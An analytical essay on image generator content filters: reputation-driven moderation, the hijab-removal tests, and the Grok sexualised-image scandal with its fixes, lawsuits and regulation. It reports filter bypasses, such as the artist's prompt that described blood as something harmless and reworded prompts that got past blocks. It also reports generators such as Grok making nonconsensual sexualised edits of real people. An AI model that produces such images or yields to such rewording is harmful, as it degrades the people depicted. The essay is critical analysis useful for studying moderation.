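Protecting a company's reputation protects other people only when the pictures that hurt them also embarrass the company. They often do, as with fake nudes of real women. But some harmful pictures attract little attention, and nobody can trace others to the product that made them. There are also pictures that embarrass the company but hurt hardly anyone. Advertisers had a similar problem earlier, when their brand safety filters took money away from legitimate news and were poor at spotting disinformation.

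### How brand safety hit the news

*From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) says that brand safety became a bigger concern once software began choosing which ads went on which pages. In 2017, AT&T, Pepsi, Verizon and other large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after finding their ads next to extremist videos. In this case, the aims of protecting the companies' reputations and protecting other people coincided, because the ads embarrassed the companies and also brought the extremists money.

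Advertisers on news sites usually protected their reputations with blocklists, which kept their ads off any article containing a listed word. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) describes lists of up to 3,000 words. They blocked ads on a New York Times story about the first image of a black hole because it contained the word "violent". Some lists still included "Manchester" two years after the bombing there. On LGBTQ news sites, the lists wrongly blocked ads on 73% of neutral or positive stories, often because of words such as "lesbian".

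CHEQ estimated that US publishers lost $2.8 billion this way in 2019, nearly a quarter of the $12 billion that advertisers spent on digital news. The figure is still in circulation, but it doesn't quite follow from the method that CHEQ describes. The study found that lists applied to 80% of ads on premium news sites, that about 40% of the space was safe, and that the lists wrongly blocked 57% of the safe articles. Together, these give

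$12 billion × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ $2.2 billion.

Leaving out the 80% gives $2.7 billion, which is much closer to the published number. The calculation also treats every blocked ad as lost income, although another advertiser may have bought the space, probably for less. CHEQ sells brand safety software, so it had a reason to make simple keyword lists look bad.

A later test on Reuters' website suggests keyword blocklists have not improved much. Integral Ad Science, a large brand safety firm, found that a typical list would block 54% of the news pages its newer software had cleared, according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*. The figure for the lifestyle section was 4%. The firm said keywords alone now block 0.25% of the ads it handles, so the practice may be fading. Reuters' digital manager disagreed, saying most advertisers still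 seemed to use extensive lists.

The newer software also makes odd decisions. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compares three brand safety firms' ratings of 3,219 articles. Of these, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one firm. That figure overstates the lost advertising, because the researchers counted an article as unsafe if Integral Ad Science put it in any of 29 categories, including politics and pop culture. The disagreements between firms are harder to dismiss. When Integral Ad Science or Oracle flagged an article for hate speech, the other disagreed 27 times out of 31. For death, injury and war, they disagreed 35 times out of 63. Hatred is evidently hard to recognise in news articles as well as in pictures.

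Tech Brew (2020) reported that an Oracle tool had marked more articles as unsafe in The Wall Street Journal, Wired and The Economist than on OANN, an American outlet that Tech Brew called "disinformation-friendly". The research found no evidence that such tools could screen for disinformation. A tool that looks for alarming words can flag an accurate report of a massacre, which has to mention killing, and miss a false story about a vaccine, which may contain none. The tools also flagged a disproportionate share of pandemic coverage. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* cites a BuzzFeed report that Integral Ad Science blocked one brand's ads more than 35 million times in March 2020.

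Many executives seem to know this is a problem. In a survey cited in a Fortune opinion piece (2025) by the people who conducted it, 84% said their organisations applied brand safety measures, but 57% thought it was a mistake to apply them to all news. A marketing manager can get into trouble over one ad beside a beheading video, but nobody complains when an ad doesn't appear beside a good article. The staff who set an image generator's filters are probably in a similar position.

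### Four kinds of picture

Two questions separate the pictures that companies worry about from the ones that hurt people.

| | Embarrasses the company | Causes the company little embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| **Hurts people** | Antisemitic propaganda made with Microsoft's free tool | A real woman's photograph with her hijab removed |
| **Hurts few people or none** | SpongeBob flying a plane towards the Twin Towers | A battle scene for a fantasy novel |

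A company that protects its reputation will try to stop both kinds of picture in the first column, but it has little reason to look for the hijab edit. It may also block the battle scene by mistake. Researchers at the University of Chicago examined more than 1,000 Reddit posts about AI moderation. Users generally said filters blocked obvious abuse well, but fiction writers complained about blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. The posts are better evidence of mistaken blocking than of missed abuse, since users mostly can't see the abuse that gets through.

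The table is only a rough guide, since someone who lost a relative in 2001 may well find the SpongeBob picture painful. A picture can also move between columns, as the hijab edit did to some extent when a newspaper wrote about it. A picture embarrasses a company only if people know whose product made it. Fact-checkers usually can't tell which generator produced the false portraits of Holocaust victims, so those portraits don't do much damage to any particular company.

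The distinction matters most when a company can't tell good requests from bad ones and has to treat a whole type of request alike. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests for some kind of picture lead to harm, that each of those does an amount of harm *h*, and that each mistaken refusal costs a legitimate user *b*. Refusing them all is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If one request in 20 leads to harm, for example, the harm has to be more than 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. A company that cares only about its reputation and its sales makes a different comparison. It refuses if

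*q* × *r* > *v*,

where *q* is the chance that such a picture causes a scandal, *r* is what the scandal costs the company, and *v* is what it loses by annoying a customer. The harm *h* does not appear in the second formula. It affects the company's decision only if it makes a scandal more likely or more expensive.

### A hijab and a dress

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian reported a test of whether chatbots would remove a Muslim woman's headscarf from her picture. The newspaper carried out the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered picture of a real woman crossing a street. Her hijab and long-sleeved dress had been removed, and the caption read "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE" (French liberty). It was unclear who had edited the picture or with what software.

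Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman when the Guardian asked them to. Gemini first replied that it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but it complied when the Guardian asked it to make the woman look more "western". Anthropic's Claude can't edit pictures, and said it wouldn't make such an edit if it could. All four companies declined to comment.

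ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. But a woman who covers her hair in front of strangers may also feel exposed by an edit that uncovers it. ChatGPT eventually conceded that removing a hijab could be "a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own rules, but the results do look as though the products have a rule about nudity and no equivalent for religious dress. They don't suggest that the products singled out Muslims, since ChatGPT also readily removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

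The test hurt nobody because the woman did not exist, and a company could reasonably let people change an imaginary character's clothes. Bot Mutiny's account also doesn't say how many times the Guardian tried each request. Repeating the test with photographs of consenting volunteers would show more directly what the products let people do to a real person.

There is some evidence that image generators allow pictures that harm other people. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit that Grok had posted sexualised pictures of her, including one without her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), her complaint says the removal of her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". No court has yet tested these allegations. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*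 describes image tools that removed hijabs when users had not asked them to.

Eviane Leidig, who studies organised hate, told the Guardian that removing a veil might not clearly break a platform's rules "but it's still harmful". An output check is unlikely to help, since the result is an ordinary picture of a woman with visible hair. In a test by BOOM, Grok responded to a prejudiced prompt by erasing a visibly Muslim man from a photograph of two men on a train, leaving a picture of one man on a train.

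### OpenAI's case for aiming at harm

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in March 2025 that filters should aim to prevent real-world harm and leave taste to users. In her post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she wrote that employees of AI companies should not decide what people are allowed to create. She also pointed out that nobody sees the jokes and ideas that excessive caution keeps people from making. Jang thought it was a mistake to demand that people justify such small pleasures against a hypothetical worst case.

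Refusals can also be insulting. OpenAI's earlier model refused requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make somebody heavier, which implied something offensive about being Asian or heavy. This is a good argument against filtering for reputation, since a company worried about its image would probably refuse both requests. But someone could use the same edits to mock a classmate, so allowing them all isn't a complete answer either.

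The hijab test, 18 months later, exposed a weakness in this approach. A company can only prevent the harms that its staff recognise. Jang's team examined their own discomfort with a request, but if nobody on the team wears a hijab, a request to remove one may not make them uncomfortable.

OpenAI replaced its restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out list, so its staff don't have to decide who is important enough to protect. But the list only helps people who know about it, and people murdered in an atrocity can't join it.

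OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm as one goal and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as part of another. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to relax its rules. The Decoder noted that competitors such as xAI had fewer restrictions, which may have put pressure on OpenAI. Jang's arguments therefore suited the company, although that doesn't make them wrong.

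### The case for filtering taste

One reason to filter for taste is respect for victims. A test based on harm tends to count only damage to living, identifiable people, but a joke about a death camp may wrong the people who died there even if it does no measurable damage. A human illustrator can refuse to draw such a joke without proving that it would hurt anybody, and it is hard to see why a company should have less freedom.

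Crude filters for bad taste also block people who want to remember the victims of atrocities. A ban on cartoon animals in concentration camps, for example, would rule out *Maus*. The argument that protecting a company's reputation protects other people supports refusing obvious mockery, but it is a poor defence of refusing every picture about a subject.

The other reason is commercial. Schools and greeting card companies need a product that won't embarrass them, and advertisers say they would pay for similar assurance. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 decision-makers at companies that each spent over $10 million a year on advertising. More than 80% worried about brand safety, and they said they would pay nearly 50% extra for a guarantee that their ads would appear only beside safe content.

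But a school's needs don't justify giving everyone the school's filter. YouTube, Meta and TikTok let advertisers choose between three levels of strictness, and an image generator could do the same for its business customers. Griffin doubts that this gives advertisers much choice, because most probably keep the default and the platforms all base their levels on similar definitions. An image generator's default would probably also matter more than the other options.

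Strict defaults also tend to hurt particular groups, as the blocked LGBTQ news stories show. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, found that policies meant to promote safety could silence marginalised people, and asked whom the safeguards were supposed to protect. The study acknowledges that companies need to block some highly harmful content, but suggests that researchers focus less on enforcing "safety" and more on supporting consent. A rule based on consent would treat the hijab and the dress alike and let an artist edit a nude self-portrait, but it is difficult to find out whether someone has consented.

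### Do companies only fix what goes viral?

Critics of reputation-driven filtering say companies fix the failures that make headlines and neglect the rest. Two of the cases described earlier fit this criticism well. Microsoft blocked Shane Jones's prompts, and OpenAI added safeguards against Mindgard's, only after journalists got involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company has good reason to look for bad outputs it can fix, since fixing them avoids bad press. It has much less reason to look for misuse it can't prevent, because it would then have to admit that it released the product knowing it could be misused that way. They recommend that outsiders lead such testing. Some outside tests now check for less obvious dangers. *FVH-Bench* (2026), for example, covers ten areas of risk beyond overtly harmful pictures, including false claims presented as fact.

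The evidence for the critics' claim is biased, though, because journalists mostly write about cases that journalists were involved in, and a company that quietly fixes a problem leaves little to report. OpenAI based its biology rules for pictures on an expert's test results, and no one has described a public scandal behind them. The critics are probably right about how companies respond under pressure, but the evidence doesn't show that companies ignore everything else.

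Concern for reputation may partly explain why filters seem to prioritise some harmful pictures over others. Griffin reports that social media companies adopted strict bans on sexual content partly because advertisers disliked anything that wasn't "family-friendly". Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that moderation tools give violent pictures less priority than sexual ones, despite comparable risks, and they found obvious pictures of self-injury that the tools had not flagged. The reason may not be that sexual content is easier to define, since the people who labelled their pictures agreed equally well about violence. The study did not test whether reputation was a cause.

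Bad publicity can also help victims, especially when campaigners organise it for them. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, groups including Sleeping Giants and Color of Change encouraged advertisers to boycott Facebook over hate speech. Shortly afterwards, the major platforms agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the advertising industry's. The interests of large advertisers and racial justice movements overlapped enough in this case to change the rules, but Griffin questions whether the two will usually want the same things.

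### What a filter cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a fake website. The email can be ordinary because the malicious part is on the website, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

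Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual pictures made without consent as an exception, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. It can refuse all such pictures only by refusing all intimate ones. Many companies do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a worthwhile trade, unlike a ban on emails. In the first formula, *h* is very large for a fake nude and *b* is fairly small.

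The same reasoning could justify refusing to remove religious clothing from photographs of real people. This would also block some legitimate users, such as a woman who has stopped wearing a hijab and wants to update an old portrait, but she could use ordinary editing software. The company would need only a rough idea of how often people make such edits to hurt someone and how much harm the edits cause, not the purpose of each request. A filter without this context is less accurate but still useful, which supports the more moderate position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*.

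Filters can also check more than they could in 2024, including uploaded photographs and earlier requests in the same conversation. When somebody asks Grok to delete a "terrorist sympathiser", the prejudice is in the request itself. But no filter on the generator can check captions added later, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to much of the propaganda from 4chan and to the false Holocaust portraits.

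They suggest looking at accounts as well as single requests, because a person's behaviour over hundreds of requests reveals more than any one of them. This would suit the hijab case, where one edit could have an innocent explanation, but somebody who uploads photographs of 50 different women and uncovers all of them probably doesn't have one. But most of the pictures would already exist by the time the company noticed.

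### When a company welcomes provocation

Concern for reputation restrains a company only if a scandal would hurt it. If a company sells its product partly on having fewer limits, a shocking picture may attract customers. In the second formula, *r* would then be negative, and the company would never refuse anything on reputational grounds.

xAI seems to be the closest real example. In a Reuters test republished by LexisNexis, Grok made sexualised pictures for 29 of 43 prompts, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical prompts that reporters gave them. Refusing was therefore technically possible.

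Advertisers have limited power over such a company. Their main brand safety group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, closed in August 2024 after X sued it. That same month, X began offering Grok's pictures to paying users, and subscriptions make a company less dependent on advertisers. App stores have more power because they can remove a product from most people's phones, but they don't have to do so. Apple and Google were still offering the Grok app in January 2026 while it reportedly continued to undress real people in pictures, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*.

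Employees can object internally. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, who says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. His claims are unproven, but if they are true, internal criticism did little to restrain xAI either.

The law can also make harm expensive for a company that doesn't mind the publicity. Virginia and Oregon are suing SpaceX, xAI's parent company, over sexualised pictures, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX Hit With Lawsuits In Two States* (2026). But laws against sexual pictures have gaps. Reuters noted that its prompts did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the US "Take It Down" law could cover. An edit that removes only a hijab would probably fall outside such laws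 too.

Privacy law may cover more cases. The British MP Jess Asato has asked a court to stop Grok from making sexualised pictures of her, relying on data protection and the misuse of private information, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Neither claim depends on nudity, so a woman whose hijab Grok had removed might be able to make a similar one. But UK data protection law covers only living people, so it does not protect someone murdered at Auschwitz whose face a spammer has replaced.

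## What did companies and governments do after the failures?

After their image generators failed in public, companies blocked particular prompts, charged for the tool, blamed its users or switched it off. Only switching it off reliably stopped offensive pictures, but this also stopped harmless ones. Outsiders have most thoroughly tested the fix xAI made in January 2026, after people had used Grok to post large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women on X. Such pictures became much rarer in public posts on X, but two weeks later Grok still produced them in response to about two thirds of reporters' direct requests. Governments have mostly responded with rules on sexual pictures and child abuse material, leaving companies to decide how to handle most pictures that mock atrocities.

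### Blocking prompts and switching features off

Blocking the reported prompt was the most common first step. After Microsoft blocked "twin towers", describing the towers still worked. After OpenAI added safeguards against Mindgard's prompt, slightly changed versions still produced disturbing pictures. Blocking a prompt does stop most people who copy it after it goes viral, because they won't bother to rewrite it. But retesting only the original wording makes the fix seem more effective than it is.

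Google twice responded by switching a feature off. It paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 and withdrew the Google Earth tool in 2026. Users could not get around either shutdown by rewording their prompts, but Gemini's users lost far more than Google Earth's, who had barely tried the new tool.

### The artist who reported his own prompt

In October 2023 Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, found a prompt that made Microsoft's Bing Image Creator draw people with their throats cut. The prompt described the blood as something harmless, which exploited a weakness that OpenAI's testers had already documented. Versions of it produced similar images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Pope Francis and members of ethnic minorities. McDuffie then decided he had gone too far and reported the prompt to Microsoft, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its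 AI is safe* (2023).

Three days earlier, Microsoft had launched a bug bounty for Bing's AI features, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting vulnerabilities. It rejected McDuffie's report after two days because the problem did not meet its requirements for a "security vulnerability". He reworded the report, and Microsoft rejected it again. The newspaper's columnist also submitted the prompt and was rejected, then tried Bing's form for reporting problematic pictures and heard nothing for a week.

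Microsoft's argument about the bounty was reasonable, because such schemes usually pay for flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over an account, and a flaw that produces gory pictures allows neither. But somebody at Microsoft should still have passed the report to the people who ran the picture filters. The company seems to have acted only after the columnist called its chief communications officer, and it later admitted that "there is more we could have done".

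In December Microsoft said it had improved its filters and would catch similar prompts. McDuffie's exact prompt had stopped working by then, but after he changed a few words, the tool still drew people with injured necks and faces. The new pictures were less bloody, and the filter caught some of them.

The columnist also tried the original prompt on about six competing products, and all but one refused it. OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3, the model behind Microsoft's tool, also blocked it. Microsoft did not explain why it wasn't using OpenAI's safeguards.

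### Three million pictures in eleven days

Grok's failure was on a much larger scale. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let people make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. X users could also tag Grok's account under someone else's photo and ask for an edit, and in December a growing number asked it to undress women. Elon Musk then announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click, and use of it rose sharply on 29 December.

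The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of what followed. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok made on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of the sampled pictures, or 65%, as sexualised and photorealistic. If the same share holds for the rest, Grok made about 3 million such pictures in eleven days, or 190 a minute. In 101 of the sampled pictures, the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000 pictures overall.

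The sample is large enough that chance would change the total by only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on far fewer pictures and could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The definition affects the total more than chance does, because the group counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The group also did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not say how many of the people were real, how many had agreed, or how many were already wearing a bikini.

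The New York Times (2026) made a separate, conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, or 41% of the posts it reviewed. The higher figure also includes men and children, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, has better evidence about consent. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and 20,000 pictures that Grok made in the same week. About 93% of the mentions were replies to another person's post. Some of those replies only asked Grok a question, but many of the people in the pictures had evidently not requested them. In one thread, a girl who appeared to be a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself. Other users then told it to sexualise her or put her in an SS uniform, and it did.

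### Charging for the tool

On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users made 22% of the pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making pictures at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The restriction therefore probably reduced the number of pictures, and it may also have made abusers easier to trace through their payments.

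But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures. AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Virginia later made the same complaint in a lawsuit, arguing that the charge "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). People who didn't want to pay could still make much more graphic pictures for free on Grok's website, Futurism (2026) noted.

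### Did the January repair hold?

On 14 January X announced a technical restriction, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes as a worldwide block on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. X also blocked newly generated pictures of that kind in countries where they are illegal.

On X itself, about half of Grok's pictures in the December sample showed people in minimal clothing, but AI Forensics found that the share had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Those dates are a little early for the announced block to explain the whole drop. The new charge, an earlier change to the filters or the bad publicity may have contributed.

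Removing the old pictures took longer. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could open the picture.

The fix was much less effective outside X. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Much of it may have shown imaginary adults, which xAI allowed. But the researchers also found deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who looked like minors, and they reported the pictures of apparent minors to French regulators. In a single test a day later, a Euronews journalist asked Grok for a sexual picture and received a refusal stating that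 xAI had blocked such content (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

Nine Reuters reporters ran a better test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, using invented stories in which the person had not consented. From 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade them.

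Reuters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. If it hadn't, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Across both rounds, Grok failed to comply 24 times, but only seven of those responses described the request as inappropriate. Some of the others were error messages, blank responses or pictures of somebody else.

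The fix worked best on public images. It stopped most of the pictures that Grok's own account had been posting publicly, which did the most damage to the company's reputation. But when a Reuters reporter told Grok he wanted a picture of a shy colleague in a bikini to share around the office as a joke, Grok still made it. In real life, such a picture could badly hurt the colleague even if it never appeared on X.

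Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January but restored access before Reuters began its second round. The reporters were in Britain and the United States, so their results may not show what Grok did for users in Malaysia. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called X's announcement "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

By June there were signs of lasting improvement. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules, and their complaints are fairly convincing evidence because they had no reason to flatter xAI. But WIRED also searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes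 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

WIRED also tried some of the prompts on Grok's competitors. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them. Gemini refused one request, but for another it eventually drew a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. The pictures WIRED found disappeared from Grok's website soon after WIRED's reporters asked about them.

In findings published that month, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI described its new protections, but the commissioner said the company had not shown that they worked. Outsiders had to test Grok with their own photographs because xAI had given them no figures to check.

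### Blaming the users

Microsoft and xAI both put much of the responsibility on users. Microsoft told The Washington Post that people were using its tool "in ways that were not intended". It had said the same about the 4chan pictures. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. AsiaOne reports that his company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, has since filed at least three federal lawsuits against users.

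Users deserve blame because someone who asks for a degrading picture of a colleague knows what it is for, while the company may not. Lawsuits against users might also deter other people, but they come after the picture exists and work only if the company can identify the user.

Microsoft's excuse fits McDuffie's case fairly well, since he worked hard to get around the filter. It is less convincing for Grok, because AI Forensics found that users had typed simple, direct prompts, and xAI could hardly call the results unforeseeable. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". xAI says it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

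Another common defence is that nobody blames Photoshop for the horrible pictures people make with it. McDuffie answered that AI lets people make such pictures far more easily and in far larger numbers. The Grok figures support him, because making 190 realistic pictures a minute by hand for eleven days would have taken an enormous staff.

### Rules on sexual pictures

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban, which the EU added to its AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

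It fills a gap that the Grok case exposed. When AI Forensics reviewed EU law in January, the AI Act required companies to mark AI-generated pictures but did not govern what the pictures showed. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, obliges X to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content, but it did not cover Grok's separate website and apps. A company could therefore restrict image generation on X under pressure from regulators and leave the same abilities available on the website and apps. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January.

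In Britain, people who make sexualised pictures of someone without their consent can face prosecution. A lawyer quoted in The Independent said xAI itself could face large fines under the Online Safety Act if it had not policed its tools properly. The company could also be criminally liable, the lawyer said, but only with proof that it had deliberately set Grok up to make such pictures.

The US federal government did little at first. In mid-January, Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described Grok as operating in the US with limited intervention. The Take It Down law might not cover the bikini pictures that Reuters requested. Law professor Wayne Unger told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, but that the states were more likely to.

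Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered the company on 16 January to stop generating explicit pictures of people without their consent. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that the companies it sued misled people about their safeguards, including the restrictions they announced in January.

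The FTC's known inquiries are broader than image generation. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the inquiry concerned safety incidents. Image generators are unlikely to be the main subject, because Anthropic's Claude can't edit pictures.

SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to International Business Times UK.

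### Laws on hateful pictures

Grok also made pictures of Adolf Hitler, Nazi flags and Islamic State executions, which Bouchaud found in the same collection as the bikini images. One user had openly asked Grok to replace a Nazi flag with an Islamic State one. The report warns that France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of such material, but the rules adopted since January do not mention this material.

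Germany's criminal code bans the public use of Nazi symbols. It also bans publicly approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace. France has banned the denial of Nazi crimes against humanity since 1990. The US constitution protects most hateful speech, including swastikas and Holocaust denial.

Where these laws exist, they mostly apply to what people publish, and whether a picture is legal can depend on its context. Germany's ban on symbols has exceptions for art, research, teaching and news reporting. A court can apply these exceptions because it knows who posted the picture, where and with what caption. A generator's filter doesn't have this information, so a company can't simply turn the German law into a filter rule.

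Prosecutors have started to apply such laws to an AI company. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris offices in an investigation that had grown to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. The denial allegation concerned text that Grok had written, not a picture.

These laws fit some of the pictures described earlier better than others. In Germany, someone who posted 4chan's cheerful Holocaust cartoon could plausibly face charges for playing down genocide, if the police could identify them. The picture of SpongeBob flying towards the Twin Towers contains no banned symbol and no denial of the attacks. Laws against denial also don't fit the spammers' invented portraits of people murdered at Auschwitz, which presented the Holocaust as real. Racist cartoons with animals might count as incitement to hatred in some countries, but a court would first have to decide what the animals meant.

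Some of the Grok pictures combined both kinds of offence. Futurism reports that in January users began making pictures of women in swastika bikinis, including a Jewish survivor of the Holocaust. A rule on intimate pictures might cover the bikini, but in most countries the swastika would make no difference to how the rule applied. AI Forensics also criticised European law as too narrow, because it tends to require sexually explicit content. Such definitions miss, for example, pictures altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, the group said.

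xAI has made one broader promise. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to identifying risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The code is voluntary, but AI Forensics argued that the EU's AI Office could open an investigation on the basis of that commitment. Identifying a risk is also a much weaker duty than preventing the picture.

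For most atrocity-related pictures, then, the rules that matter are the companies' own, such as Microsoft's ban on depicting acts of terrorism. Each company decides how strictly to enforce its rules and can change them at any time. Consumer protection law may provide an indirect check, because Virginia's argument about misleading promises does not depend on the pictures being sexual. A state could try the same claim against a company that advertised filters against hateful pictures but didn't really have them, though this would also give companies a reason to promise less.
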